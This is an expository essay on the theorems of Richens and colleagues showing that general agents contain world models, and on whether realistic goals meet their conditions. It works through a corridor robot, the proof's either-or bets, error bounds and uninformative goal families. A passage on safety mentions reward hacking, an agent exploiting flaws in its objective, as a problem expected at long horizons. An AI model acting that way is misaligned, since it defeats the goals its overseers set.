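# Do real training goals meet the conditions of the proofs that general agents need world models?

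## Agents, goals and world models: the terms of the question

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns from experience which actions bring about a desired outcome. Researchers have long disagreed about whether an agent that handles many different tasks well needs a world model, meaning learned knowledge of how its surroundings respond to its actions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that it does under certain conditions. The main condition is that the agent must do well on a large and rather peculiar set of goals. The theorem applies to working systems only to the extent that they meet this condition or come close to it.

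### A robot in a corridor

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) describes a small environment that is enough to introduce most of the terms. A robot moves left or right in a corridor with five positions, numbered −2 to 2. A right move succeeds with probability *p* and a left move with probability *q*. If a move fails, the robot stays where it is. If it successfully moves outward from either end, it returns to the middle.

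This is a controlled Markov process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), each giving the probability that taking action *a* in state *s* leads next to state *s*′. If *p* is 0.8, then P(1 | 0, right) is 0.8 and P(0 | 0, right) is 0.2. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. The process has no built-in reward, so no position is better than another until somebody sets a goal. Richens and colleagues add the standard assumptions that there are finitely many states and at least two actions, that the probabilities stay fixed over time, and that every state can be reached from every other.

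A policy is a rule for choosing the next action from the history so far. A goal-conditioned agent is a policy that also takes a goal as input, so the same robot in the same position may go left for one goal and right for another.

### Composite goals and failure rate

The simplest goal specifies some acceptable states or actions and a time: now, at the next step, or eventually. Several of these in a fixed order make a sequence, ⟨φ₁, φ₂, …, φₙ⟩, in which the agent must achieve each sub-goal before the next one counts. A composite goal is a list of alternative sequences, ψ₁ ∨ ψ₂ ∨ … ∨ ψₘ, where ∨ means "or", and the agent succeeds by completing any one of them. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence, and its width is the number of sequences. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine in N prescribed steps or find an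 engineer and raise the alarm. That goal has width 2 and depth N, since the repair is the longer sequence.

The failure rate δ measures how far an agent falls short of the best possible policy. An agent π has failure rate at most δ on a family of goals if, for every goal ψ in the family,

P(π achieves ψ) ≥ (1 − δ) × (the highest probability with which any policy achieves ψ).

In the corridor example, the robot could be given the goal of reaching either end and then being back in the middle on the very next step. It can retry failed moves on the way out, so it eventually reaches an end, but it gets only one attempt at the return. The left-hand route therefore succeeds with probability *q* and the right-hand route with probability *p*. If *q* is 0.9 and *p* is 0.8, a robot that goes right has a success probability one ninth below the best possible, which is a failure rate of about 0.11. An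 observer who knows that the robot's failure rate is at most δ, and who sees it settle on the left-hand route, can conclude that *q* ≥ (1 − δ)*p*, which is a fact about the environment.

An agent's failure rate is measured relative to the best possible policy. If that policy succeeds in only one of a hundred attempts, an agent that does equally well has a failure rate of zero.

### What counts as a world model

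Zhu (2026) calls the meaning of the term *world model* "surprisingly ambiguous" in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*. People apply it to video generators, learned simulators and much else. Richens and colleagues use it narrowly, for any estimate P̂ of the transition probabilities with bounded error: |P̂(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) − P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*)| ≤ ε.

That differs from a representation of the current state. An experiment that Richens and Everitt (2024) discuss in *Robust agents learn causal world models* found that a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello internally represented the current position on the board. A robot might track its position in the corridor perfectly without having any information about whether moves to the right work eight times in ten or twice in ten.

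It also matters whether the agent uses a model to plan or its policy only encodes one. Suppose a robot stores only a lookup table from goals and histories to moves. No entry predicts anything, but someone who read enough entries could narrow down *p* and *q*, because only certain values would make all those moves good. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent plans with it.

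A post on the earlier 2024 theorem, *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”*, argues that "world model" should mean a part of the agent's cognition that the agent itself queries, whereas the theorem shows only that an outsider can reconstruct a model by querying the agent. The post compares this with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which lets an observer derive a utility function from someone's betting behaviour without implying that the bettor has such a function in their head. This caution about mechanism seems right, but the informational claim still stands, because barring luck, producing a table that good requires information about *p* and *q*.

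### Model-based and model-free learning

The question mattered because one of reinforcement learning's two traditions, the model-free one, seemed to avoid world models altogether. Model-based methods first estimate the transition probabilities and rewards from data, then plan with those estimates (*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Model-free methods skip the first step. Some, such as Q-learning, learn values by estimating the reward to expect after each action in each state. Others, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) classes as policy optimisation, adjust the policy directly.

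Q-values are appealing partly because they can take less storage than a full model. A full model of the corridor is a table of 50 probabilities (five states, two actions, five possible next states), most of them zero, while the Q-values for one goal number only ten. But those Q-values can leave out information about where moves lead. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) describes a maze in which the value of each position depends only on its distance from the goal. The Q-values there indicate whether a move brings the agent closer to the goal, but not which of several equally distant positions it leads to, so quite different mazes can have identical Q-values. An agent with Q-values for five corridor goals stores 50 numbers, as many as the full model, and it is no longer obvious that it has avoided learning a model.

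The best-known case against models came from robotics. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Representation*, described mobile robots built from parallel layers, each connecting perception directly to action, with no shared central representation. The robots ran unsupervised in ordinary offices. Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model, and Richens and colleagues concede that later model-free agents have largely supported this view. Accurate models of real environments are very hard to learn, so a way to achieve general competence without them would be very useful.

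As Nayebi (2026) points out in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, classical results show that an agent *can* control a system optimally by using a world model, but they leave open whether it has to use one. Conant and Ashby's much-quoted good regulator theorem, from 1970, proves less than its reputation suggests. Richens and colleagues object that it establishes only that the agent's policy is deterministic, which is true even of a policy that takes the same action everywhere.

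The 2025 theorem applies to any agent whose failure rate is at most some δ below 1 on every composite goal up to depth *n*, where *n* is greater than 1. Such an agent's policy alone determines an estimate of every transition probability, with an error bound that tightens as *n* grows or δ falls. Model-free methods therefore don't avoid the need for a world model in agents this competent, because the finished policy contains one even if its designers never built it.

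### Variety in environments: the 2024 theorem

A year earlier Richens and Everitt had proved a related result in which the environment varies and the utility function stays fixed. The agent makes a single decision, and the utility function scores the outcome. The environment is a causal network, made up of variables, arrows from causes to effects, and the probabilities attached to them. Interventions change this network from case to case. An intervention might move an object, hold a variable at a set value or add noise. The agent learns which intervention has taken place and must choose a policy whose expected utility is within δ of the best.

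If it can do this for all "local" interventions (those that change a variable's value without reference to other variables) and for random mixtures of them, then for almost all such environments its policies determine an approximate causal model of everything upstream of the utility. The model's error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. In the proof, an investigator mixes two interventions that call for different decisions and gradually shifts the proportions from one to the other. The ratio at which the agent's decision switches satisfies an equation in the network's unknown probabilities. By choosing interventions carefully, the investigator can solve for these probabilities one after another, working back from the utility.

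Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has already received some treatment. The doctor cannot experiment on the patients but must still rank them by risk, which requires knowing how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. Real agents may seldom be told what has changed, but adapting without that information is strictly harder, so it requires at least the same knowledge.

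The 2024 theorem excludes changes of objective, while the 2025 theorem assumes a fixed environment. The 2024 theorem also applies only to "unmediated" decisions, such as diagnosis or classification, where the decision does not alter the variables that the utility depends on. It therefore does not cover the corridor, where every successful move changes the robot's position. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the 2024 theorem to sequential decisions in 2025.

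According to Richens and colleagues, adapting to new environments also takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals in a familiar one. Suppose the state consists of two variables that change together. Transition probabilities are enough to plan for any goal, but in general they do not determine which variable causes the other within a single time step. An agent needs to know this if it has to cope when someone interferes with one of the variables. Success across many tasks therefore does not show that an agent can handle changes to its environment.

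### Expressible, trained, tested, competent

To say that an agent "has many goals" can mean several things, and most loose applications of the 2025 theorem slide from one to another. For any family of goals it helps to ask:

- Can anyone express these goals to the agent? If its goal input is a target position, there is no way to request "make this transition at most three times in ten".
- Did its developers train it on them?
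- Did anyone test it on them?
- Is it competent at them, in the sense of a low failure rate?

The theorem requires competence at a goal, which includes being able to express it, since the policy has to accept the goal as input. Training history is not part of the condition, so training on many goals does not satisfy it by itself, and training on only a few does not show that the agent lacks a world model. Letcher and colleagues trained a simulated two-jointed arm on just four goals, all fingertip positions. They then extracted a model of the arm's motion from its Q-values and trained new policies entirely inside that model. These policies were close to optimal at reaching a target joint velocity. The original agent held the information needed for this task, but the new policies were the ones competent at it.

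Testing an agent on a sample of goals can support a claim about its average performance fairly well, but it gives much weaker support for a claim about its worst case. In the experiments of Richens and colleagues, every agent failed some goals completely at every depth they tried, even where its average failure rate was low. Those agents violate the theorem's worst-case condition, which limits failure on each goal in the family. They can still satisfy an average-case condition, which limits only the mean failure over a distribution of goals. Nayebi's theorems start from a condition of this kind.

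### Why many goals may carry little information

The corridor goal was to reach either end and then the middle. We can create unlimited variations by adding steps at the start, such as visiting position 1, or visiting 1, then −1, then 1 again. These goals are distinct and call for different routes, but they are correlated because each ends in the same comparison between *p* and *q*. An agent that performs perfectly on a million of them reveals which probability is larger, but not whether the pair is 0.8 and 0.9 or 0.1 and 0.2.

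A single choice under an either-or goal separates two cases that the million goals could not. The robot starts in the middle, and its first move commits it to one of two incompatible outcomes. If it moves right, it must reach the right end and return to the middle at the next step. If it moves left, it must do the equivalent on the left twice in a row. These options succeed with probabilities *p* and *q*², respectively. When *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.9, the best first move is left, because 0.81 is greater than 0.8. When *p* is 0.1 and *q* is 0.2, the best first move is right, because 0.1 is greater than 0.04.

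Letcher and colleagues make the general point that each goal places one constraint on the unknown probabilities, and a constraint that already follows from the others adds nothing. Many goals may therefore add little information. The proof also doesn't need most of the possible composite goals. Their number grows doubly exponentially with depth, as Cifuentes notes, but the 2025 proof uses only a small subset of them.

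## The 2025 proof and the goals it uses

Richens and colleagues presented *General agents need world models* at a machine-learning conference in July 2025. Its main result is Theorem 1. The proof centres on goals that would be unusual to give a robot. Each is a task designed so that the agent's first action reveals the answer to a question about one transition probability.

### What Theorem 1 states

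The theorem keeps the standard assumptions about the environment: it is finite, unchanging and "communicating", the technical word for every state being reachable from every other. It adds that the agent observes the state fully and that its policy is deterministic, so the same goal and the same history always produce the same action. If the agent's failure rate is at most δ on every composite goal up to depth *n*, the estimate P̂ of each transition probability P satisfies

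|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

Suppose the true probability is 0.5, the hardest case, and the agent's failure rate δ is at most 0.1. To guarantee an estimate within 0.05 of the truth, the agent must be competent at goals of depth 225. For an estimate within 0.01, the required depth is 5,557. Greater depth can also make up for a high failure rate: at δ = 0.9, an estimate within 0.05 is guaranteed at depth 2,001. Richens and colleagues stress that for any δ below 1, the estimate becomes as accurate as one likes if the depth *n* is large enough, so even an agent that often fails at very long goals must have an accurate model.

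This bound holds for every δ and *n* but is fairly loose. When δ is small and *n* is large, the error scales as δ/√*n* plus 1/*n*, so an optimal agent's error (δ = 0) scales as 1/*n*. At *n* = 1 the bound gives no information, and a companion theorem confirms that one-step goals reveal nothing.

### One transition, tried many times

Suppose the corridor robot's right move now succeeds with probability *p* = 0.3. An investigator wants to learn *p* from the policy, without watching the robot move. The transition being tested is from position 0 to position 1 under the action "right".

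Each trial of this transition has two sub-goals. The robot must eventually be at position 0 and move right, and at the next step it must be either at position 1 (a success) or anywhere else (a failure). It then returns to position 0 for another trial. A sequence of ten trials specifies the outcome of each one, for example success, failure, failure, success, and so on. If the sequence specifies *r* successes, the robot completes it with probability *p*ʳ(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁻ʳ, provided that it always gets back to position 0.

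Given enough time, the robot returns to position 0 with probability 1. In a finite, communicating environment, some route leads there from anywhere with a probability above zero. If the robot strays from this route it can try again, and the goal sets no deadline. This argument doesn't cover many ordinary situations, because an action that does irreversible damage may rule out all later trials. For example, if a vase breaks when it is dropped in the first trial, it can't be dropped again in a second.

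The proof also has to show that no policy does better than *p*ʳ(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁻ʳ. Richens and colleagues do this by adding an imaginary action that returns the agent to the starting state of the trial from anywhere. The extra action cannot lower the best achievable probability of success, because the agent is free to ignore it. In the enlarged environment, the best policy is to use the new action after every trial, and it succeeds with exactly the probability above. The robot that walks back in the real corridor achieves the same probability, so no policy can do better there either. The best achievable probability therefore does not depend on the layout of the corridor or on any transition probability except *p*.

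The proof also assumes that the environment's probabilities never change and depend only on the present state and action. So *p* is the same in every trial, and the trials are independent, like tosses of a biased coin.

The order of the successes doesn't matter to the investigator, so a composite goal can list every ordering that contains exactly *r* successes. Each run of the robot can satisfy at most one of these orderings, so their probabilities add up to the binomial probability of *r* successes in ten tosses of that coin.

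### The fork

The investigator combines these pieces into an either-or goal with a threshold *k*. For *k* = 3, the goal is either to move right first and then have at most three of ten right moves from position 0 succeed, or to move left first and then have four or more succeed.

The opening move only marks which outcome the robot is betting on. Nayebi, who uses the same device, calls the two opening moves "marker" actions. In the construction of Richens and colleagues, the marker for "at most *k*" is the action under test, and any other action can mark "more than *k*". After the opening move, the robot can't affect how many of the ten trials succeed. It can refuse to carry them out, but then it fails whichever way it bet. If it does carry them out, its bet is the only choice that affects its chance of meeting the goal.

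Write X for the number of successes in the ten trials. A robot that opens with a right move succeeds with probability P(X ≤ *k*) at best, and one that opens with a left move succeeds with probability P(X > *k*) at best. These two probabilities sum to 1, so the better bet always wins at least half the time and none of these goals is hopeless. A deterministic policy makes the same bet whenever the investigator poses the same goal from the same starting state. If the robot's failure rate is at most δ, then

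- a right move implies P(X ≤ *k*) ≥ (1 − δ) P(X > *k*), and
- a left move implies P(X > *k*) ≥ (1 − δ) P(X ≤ *k*).

In an environment with more than two actions, the agent could also start with a third action. It would then be certain to fail, which can't happen if its failure rate is below 1.

### Reading off the estimate

The investigator now raises *k* one step at a time and notes when the robot changes its bet. When *p* is 0.3, "more than 0 successes" is a good bet and "more than 9" is a terrible one, so the robot must switch somewhere in between. The probabilities for ten trials are as follows.

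| *k* | P(X ≤ *k*) | P(X > *k*) | Bet of an optimal agent | Bets open to an agent with δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.972 | more than *k* | more than *k* |
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 | more than *k* | more than *k* |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 | more than *k* | either |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 | at most *k* | either |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 | at most *k* | at most *k* |
| 5 | 0.953 | 0.047 | at most *k* | at most *k* |

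An optimal agent switches at *k* = 3. Algorithm 1, which Richens and colleagues derive from the proof, finds *k*\*, the smallest *k* at which the agent bets on "at most *k*". It then subtracts a half from *k*\* and divides by the number of trials. Here the estimate is 2.5/10, or 0.25, and the true value is 0.3.

An agent with a failure rate δ of 0.5 may already bet on "at most 2" at *k* = 2, since 0.383 is more than half of 0.617. At *k* = 3 it may still bet on "more than 3", since 0.350 is more than half of 0.650. By *k* = 4 it must bet on "at most 4". The switch may therefore fall at 2, 3 or 4, which gives an estimate of 0.15, 0.25 or 0.35. If δ is below about 0.38, the agent in this example can switch only at 3.

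Ten trials give only a coarse estimate of *p*, even when the agent is optimal. An optimal agent switches at 3 for any *p* between roughly 0.26 and 0.355, and an investigator could work backwards from the binomial table to report that range. Algorithm 1's estimate of 0.25 lies just outside it, so the algorithm is slightly less accurate than the evidence allows. The estimate is worse for rare events. If *p* is below about 0.067, an optimal agent bets on "at most 0" from the start, and the investigator cannot tell a transition that happens one time in twenty from one that never happens. Richens and colleagues accept this limit as a general property of their result. An imperfect agent, or one competent only up to a limited depth, may know nothing about sufficiently rare transitions, and its model need only cover the common ones.

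The estimate has two versions. The first is the plain ratio of *k*\* to the number of trials, which is 0.3 in the example, and its error bound holds for all values of δ. The second subtracts a half from *k*\* before dividing, and comes from the analysis for small δ and many trials. The plain ratio is exactly right for transitions that always or never happen, because an agent with a failure rate below 1 never bets on an impossible outcome. Algorithm 1 as printed starts from *k* = 1 and subtracts the half, so with ten trials it returns 0.95 for transitions that always happen and 0.05 for those that never do. It also estimates each probability separately, so the estimates for an action's possible outcomes may not sum to 1. For example, if an action has two possible outcomes, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, an optimal agent's bets lead to estimates of 0.25 and 0.65, which sum to 0.9.

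Algorithm 1 works out a world model from an agent's policy and its goals. It complements the older methods of planning, which works out a policy from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning, which works out the goal from a policy and a model.

### From the switch to the error bound

The two inequalities for the agent's bets pin the switch between limits. At *k*\* the agent bets on "at most *k*\*", and one step earlier it still bet on "more than". Rearranging both conditions gives

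P(X ≤ *k*\*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) and P(X ≥ *k*\*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ).

For an optimal agent, the right-hand side is one half, so *k*\* is the median number of successes. The median of a binomial distribution is within one of its mean, which is the number of trials times *p*, so *k*\* divided by the number of trials is close to *p*. With δ = 0.5, the right-hand side drops to one third. The switch may then move away from the median, but not far into either tail, because the tails contain too little probability.

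To turn this into a bound, Richens and colleagues use the one-sided Chebyshev inequality. It states that a random quantity lies *c* or more standard deviations above its mean with probability at most 1/(1 + *c*²), and the same holds below the mean. Combined with the limits on *k*\*, this gives *c*² ≤ 1/(1 − δ). If T is the number of trials, the standard deviation of X is √[T*p*(1 − *p*)], and it follows that

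|*k*\*/T − *p*| ≤ √[ *p*(1 − *p*) / (T(1 − δ)) ].

A sequence with T trials has depth *n* = 2T + 1, because each trial takes two sub-goals and the opening move takes one. Replacing T by (*n* − 1)/2 then gives the formula in the theorem. In the example, with ten trials and δ = 0.5, the bound is about 0.2, while the plain ratio is never off by more than 0.1.

Long goals require an accurate model because small errors in it lead to bad bets. Suppose an agent believes *p* is 0.31 when it is really 0.3. With ten trials (depth 21), it bets exactly as an optimal agent would. With 10,000 trials (depth 20,001), it expects about 3,100 successes, so it bets on "more than 3,099". The true expectation is 3,000, with a standard deviation of about 46, so the bet wins only 1.5 per cent of the time. The agent's failure rate on that goal is above 0.98.

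That casts some doubt on the claim that depth makes up for a high failure rate. The claim is mathematically true, but it assumes that the failure rate δ stays constant as the depth *n* grows. For an agent with a fixed and slightly wrong model, δ rises towards 1 as the goals get longer.

### How many goals the proof needs

With ten trials, each either-or goal has a depth of 21. It has to list all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of success and failure, with some under one opening move and the rest under the other. For *k* = 3, the split is 176 patterns with at most three successes and 848 with more. Algorithm 1 runs *k* from 1 to 10, so it uses ten such goals for each transition.

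Richens and colleagues' own experiment used an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, which gives 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 combinations of starting state, action and next state. The investigator therefore needs 20,000 goals. At most five next states are possible after any action, so at most 500 transitions have a probability above zero, but an investigator who knows nothing about the environment cannot tell in advance which ones.

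A binary search requires fewer questions, as Richens and colleagues point out. It finds the switch among ten thresholds with four questions instead of ten. The agent must still be able to handle any of the ten, because its answers determine which thresholds come up.

Twenty thousand is a modest number for machine learning. The width of the goals is a more serious obstacle. The 0.05 guarantee at δ = 0.1 needs 112 trials, and a goal with 112 trials lists 2¹¹² patterns, or about 5 × 10³³, which is too many to write out or give to an agent. The agent would instead have to accept a compact notation for "at most *k* successes in 112 trials" and be competent at goals written in it. Cifuentes notes this exponential growth in the original goals and gives a later proof that needs a width of only two.

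These goals can reveal more about a transition than a single objective, which is the more usual case. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) considers an agent that perfectly maximises a single reward function over states. An observer who starts with no knowledge of the environment learns from the agent's policy which action it chooses in each state. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is 46 bits of information about an environment with 2,000 unknown probabilities. The ten either-or goals can yield up to 3.3 bits about a single transition, because the agent can switch between the two options at any of ten positions, and more trials yield more.

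### Every goal, or only these

The theorem's condition covers far more goals than the proof uses. The corridor has only ten pairs of state and action, but these form 1,024 possible sets of acceptable pairs. Each set can be combined with any of three time conditions, which gives 3,072 ways to write a single sub-goal and about 9.4 million sequences of depth 2. A composite goal is any selection from these sequences, so the number of composite goals of depth 2 has about 2.8 million digits. Many of these goals are equivalent or trivial, but no developer could train or test an agent on more than a tiny fraction of the rest.

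Richens and colleagues say they chose the broad condition only for simplicity, and they expect that many other small sets of goals would work as well as the either-or ones. This answers the objection that no real agent is good at everything.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, make that objection precise. They consider suboptimal deterministic policies that depend only on the goal and the current state. For any such policy and any δ below 1, they prove that the failure rate exceeds δ on some sufficiently deep goal. For example, if an agent completes a certain step 99 per cent as often as the best policy would, and a goal requires that step a hundred times in succession, the shortfalls compound to a failure rate of 63 per cent. Lu and colleagues conclude that guarantees over all goals are unattainable and that competence will inevitably be uneven. They illustrate this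 with an agent that works on websites, where success often depends on one step, such as logging in or submitting a checkout form, and the agent can be quite wrong about everything else and still succeed.

Their result does not contradict Theorem 1, which fixes the maximum depth in advance. An agent could meet the condition at depth 21 and break it at depth 2,001. The result also doesn't change the fact that the proof uses a few goals for each transition. The ten goals about moving right from position 0 yield an estimate of the probability of that move, even if the agent is not competent at goals about other transitions. Lu and colleagues build on this by defining, for each transition, the set of goals whose best achievable success depends only on that transition's probability. The either-or goals belong to such sets. So an agent that is competent at only some goals still yields a partial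 model, and this reading of the theorem is more useful than the all-or-nothing one.

The proof's narrowness also limits which agents it covers. An agent might be excellent at millions of goals that include none of the bets the proof uses. It would very probably know a great deal about its environment, and another argument might show that it does, but this proof would not apply to it. A proof of this kind covers an agent only if the agent is competent at these particular bets, or at another set of goals that someone has shown to be sufficient.

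### How an agent with a good model can fail

The either-or goals test very little besides the one probability. Cifuentes points out that an agent can choose its opening move and then wander at random. Since there is no deadline, it will return to the right place, and to the right action, as often as the goal requires, so it needs no skill at finding its way. It must understand only the probability and "the arithmetic" of which bet is more likely to succeed. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for slowness might change this, and might even falsify the version of the result that covers agents with a limited view of their surroundings.

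The agent can choose its bet with simple arithmetic. If it multiplies *p* by the number of trials and compares the result with *k*, it will bet correctly except when the two are very close, and then a mistake barely lowers its chance of success. Reading the goal is much harder. The agent has to recognise that a list of 1,024 patterns reduces to a choice between "at most three" and "four or more", and that its first move declares which it expects. Ordinary navigation and manipulation tasks don't teach an agent to do this.

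Suppose an agent has a perfect internal model but handles long lists of alternatives badly and always pursues whichever comes first. If the "at most" patterns come first, it always chooses them, and in the example its failure rate at *k* = 1 is 0.82. Algorithm 1 finds a switch at the first threshold and returns 0.05 for this transition and every other transition in the environment. These estimates are worthless even though the agent's model is perfect. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may learn a world model and still violate their condition, for instance through planning errors, and that methods that inspect its internal activations may then find what their algorithm misses. In their experiment, however, the extraction worked well with agents that failed some goals completely.

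So if an agent succeeds at these goals, its policy encodes the probability, but an agent that fails may still have it.

These goals also do not measure how quickly an agent adapts, because the agent must place its bet with its first move, before it has carried out a single trial. A robot that arrives in an unfamiliar corridor, tries a few moves and quickly adapts will do well at many practical tasks. It will do badly here, because whatever it learns in the first few trials comes too late to change the bet. People often work in this way, and most could not say in advance, to within five percentage points, how often a familiar door sticks. They can still get through the door, but they do not meet the theorem's standard for a general agent with respect to it.

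Richens and colleagues describe a variant that assumes the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own model, rather than in the real environment. The same algorithm then recovers that model, accurate or not, with the same error bound. This version would suit an investigator who wants to know what an agent believes. However, it presupposes that the agent has a model, so it cannot prove that one is necessary, and it still requires an agent that can understand the goals.

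### The authors' conclusions

The best-known conclusion Richens and colleagues draw from the theorem is that there is no model-free path to general agents. On their conference poster they phrase it as "No model-free path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and recommend that the field concentrate on learning good world models. The conclusion is correct for agents that satisfy the theorem's condition, regardless of how real systems behave. The version about AGI needs a further premise, that any system that deserves the name would have a low failure rate on these bets or on some equivalent set of goals. This is plausible for a system that knows its environment thoroughly and can interpret any goal it is given, but much less obvious for one that relies on learning quickly on the spot.

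The theorem rules out avoiding a world model through model-free learning, but it doesn't show that engineers get a better agent by training the model separately. Richens and colleagues recommend building explicit models because of their known advantages, such as needing less data and allowing formal planning.

A second conclusion concerns emergent capabilities, which are abilities a system has without being trained for them. In principle, an accurate model is enough to work out a good policy for any well-defined objective. If training on simple tasks forces an agent to acquire such a model, the model could support tasks that the agent never met in training. This argument has two weak points. First, the training tasks must be of the kind that reveals a world model, and the agent must be good at them, so this conclusion does depend on the goals real agents master. Second, the agent must be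 able to use the information in the model for planning, which the theorem does not address.

Richens and colleagues extend the idea to animals. A creature that had to choose correctly the first time, because a mistake could be fatal, would need a world model, which could then support imagination or reasoning about other creatures. They suggest that this explanation could replace theories that trace such abilities to complex social life or uncertain food supplies. But an animal that chooses between a plainly safe route and a plainly dangerous one learns only which is safer. To satisfy the theorem, it would have to choose well at many finely graded thresholds, and the paper offers no evidence that animals face such choices in nature.

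Richens and colleagues also infer a limit on what AI can do. If general competence requires an accurate model, achieving it is at least as hard as learning that model. The lay summary of *General agents need world models* shortens this to "no capability without understanding", which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports. An agent can be very capable at a narrow range of goals, or at goals that allow endless retries, with little knowledge of the transition probabilities. The limit applies to an agent that must perform across a revealing family of goals, and how much it matters in practice depends on how many useful tasks belong to such families. Richens and colleagues also allow for some learning on the job in domains that no one can model in advance.

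Their most practical conclusion is about safety. Several proposals for safe AI need a predictive model of the environment to check an agent's plans before it acts, but people may be unable to build one for environments they don't understand. If a capable agent's policy contains a model, people could extract it from the agent. The method requires only the agent's answers to goals, so it would work on a system with secret internal workings. It would also become more accurate as the agent became more competent over long horizons, which is when the authors expect problems such as reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the objective) to become important.

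This depends entirely on the agent being competent at the goals in the questions, which is hard to verify. To calculate a failure rate on an either-or goal, a tester must know the best achievable probability of success, which follows from *p*, the number the tester is trying to find. The tester could let the agent attempt the goals and count the results. But a hundred attempts at a ten-trial goal contain a thousand trials of the transition, and counting successes among those gives *p* to within about 0.015 (one standard error), which is more precise than the estimate from the bets. The extraction is therefore most valuable where nobody can run the trials, as in the unfamiliar environments for which it is proposed. There the tester has to assume the agent is competent, or infer it from goals whose answers are already known.

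All of these applications assume that the theorem's goals resemble what people want from AI. Richens and colleagues describe the goals as a simple class "we might reasonably expect an agent to be capable of", and state that this class includes instruction following. In one of their examples, a cleaning robot must go to the kitchen and turn on the dishwasher at the next step. In another, a robot must clean the kitchen and the living room in either order and then return to its charger, which is a composite goal of width 2 and depth 3. Some instructions fall outside the class, such as the standing rule "never enter the nursery". That rule needs the condition "always", which Richens and colleagues leave out, although a long enough goal can impose the rule for a fixed number of steps.

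The class of goals includes both the cleaning tasks and the ten-trial bets, but an agent can be good at the cleaning tasks without being good at the bets. A robot that is allowed to retry whenever its brush jams can clean both rooms every time, even if it has not learned how often the brush jams.

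## Goal families that reveal little about the environment

As with the cleaning robot that can retry for ever, an agent can be perfect on millions of goals while its policy reveals almost nothing about the environment's transition probabilities. A family of goals reveals a probability only if the best action would change when that probability changes. In some ordinary families, the best action is the same whatever the probabilities are.

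### One-step goals

Richens and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that "myopic" goals reveal little about the environment. These goals require the agent to be in one of a set of acceptable states immediately after its first action. The family is large, since an environment with 20 states has over a million such sets. Lists of alternatives add no new goals, because "be in set A or be in set B" is itself a one-step goal for the two sets combined.

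To be optimal on the whole family, the agent only has to choose, for each state and set, the action most likely to lead from that state into that set, which doesn't require the probability itself. Suppose the corridor robot's controls do nothing, so each state has its own fixed odds for where the robot moves next, whatever action it takes. At position 0, it moves to position 1 with probability *c* and to position −1 otherwise. All actions then tie for every one-step goal, so every table of best actions is optimal, including the one the investigator observed. That table is therefore compatible with any value of *c* between 0 and 1. The same argument works for every other transition, so no algorithm can extract a bound on these probabilities from such a policy.

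Ruling out exact ties between actions doesn't help much, even if environments with useless controls are rare and this robot's controls plainly work. Take an environment in which every one-step goal has a single best action, and change it so that the next state comes from the original environment with probability 0.001 and otherwise from a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on the action. This makes the differences between actions a thousand times smaller but leaves their order unchanged, so the best actions stay the same. Yet the fixed distribution, which can be anything, now almost entirely determines the transition probabilities. To get a useful bound, the investigator would need to know in advance roughly how much difference the actions make.

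Theorem 2 is a worst-case result. It excludes guaranteed bounds, but a typical environment may still allow better guesses. Suppose two actions can each lead through the same door, and an observer considers all values of their probabilities of doing so equally likely, so the expected value for each is one half. If an optimal agent picks the first action, the expected values become two thirds for the first and one third for the second. The observer has learned one bit but still can't exclude any value for either probability.

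Richens and colleagues conclude that agents need world models only when their goals have several sub-goals and a horizon of many steps. But many such goals don't require a world model either.

### Reaching a state with no time limit

A reach goal requires the agent to arrive at a given state eventually. It has a depth of 1, but Theorem 2 doesn't cover it, because the agent may take any number of steps.

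An agent that knows nothing about the probabilities can be optimal for every reach goal. Suppose it chooses its actions at random. As in the 2025 proof, some route leads to the target from every state, and a random agent has some chance of following it. Let *c* be the smallest chance, over all starting states, that the agent arrives within *n* − 1 moves, where *n* is the number of states. The agent misses the target in one block of *n* − 1 moves with probability at most 1 − *c*, and in *k* successive blocks with probability at most (1 − *c*)ᵏ. This bound shrinks to zero as *k* grows, so the agent arrives with probability 1. No policy can do better, so the agent's failure rate is zero.

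The same reasoning applies to itineraries, such as visiting position 2, then −1, then 2 again. The corridor has 9,765,625 itineraries with ten stops, and the wandering robot is optimal for all of them, as well as for any list of alternatives made from them. It ignores the goal and would behave the same way in any other environment with two actions. So an observer who examines its policy and knows it is optimal for all these goals learns nothing about *p* or *q*.

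Theorem 1 assumes a deterministic policy, which excludes this robot, but a deterministic agent can succeed with just as little information about its environment. It can try every finite sequence of left and right moves in order of length, while continuing to repeat the earlier ones. For any target, some sequence has a positive probability of reaching it from every possible starting position. One can build this sequence by joining sequences that each work for one position. The agent tries it infinitely often, so it reaches the target with probability 1.

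Neither agent resembles anything an engineer would build. We can construct a more purposeful one from a lemma in the 2025 proof. Richens and colleagues work backwards from the target state, listing the states from which some action could lead directly to it, then the states from which some action could lead to one of those, and so on until the list is complete. This gives every state a next state to aim for and an action that might reach it. If the action fails, the agent continues from the state it reaches instead. Richens and colleagues let the agent pick the action most likely to work at each step, but the proof relies only on that action having some chance of working. The agent therefore needs to know which transitions are possible, but it can be wrong about all their probabilities.

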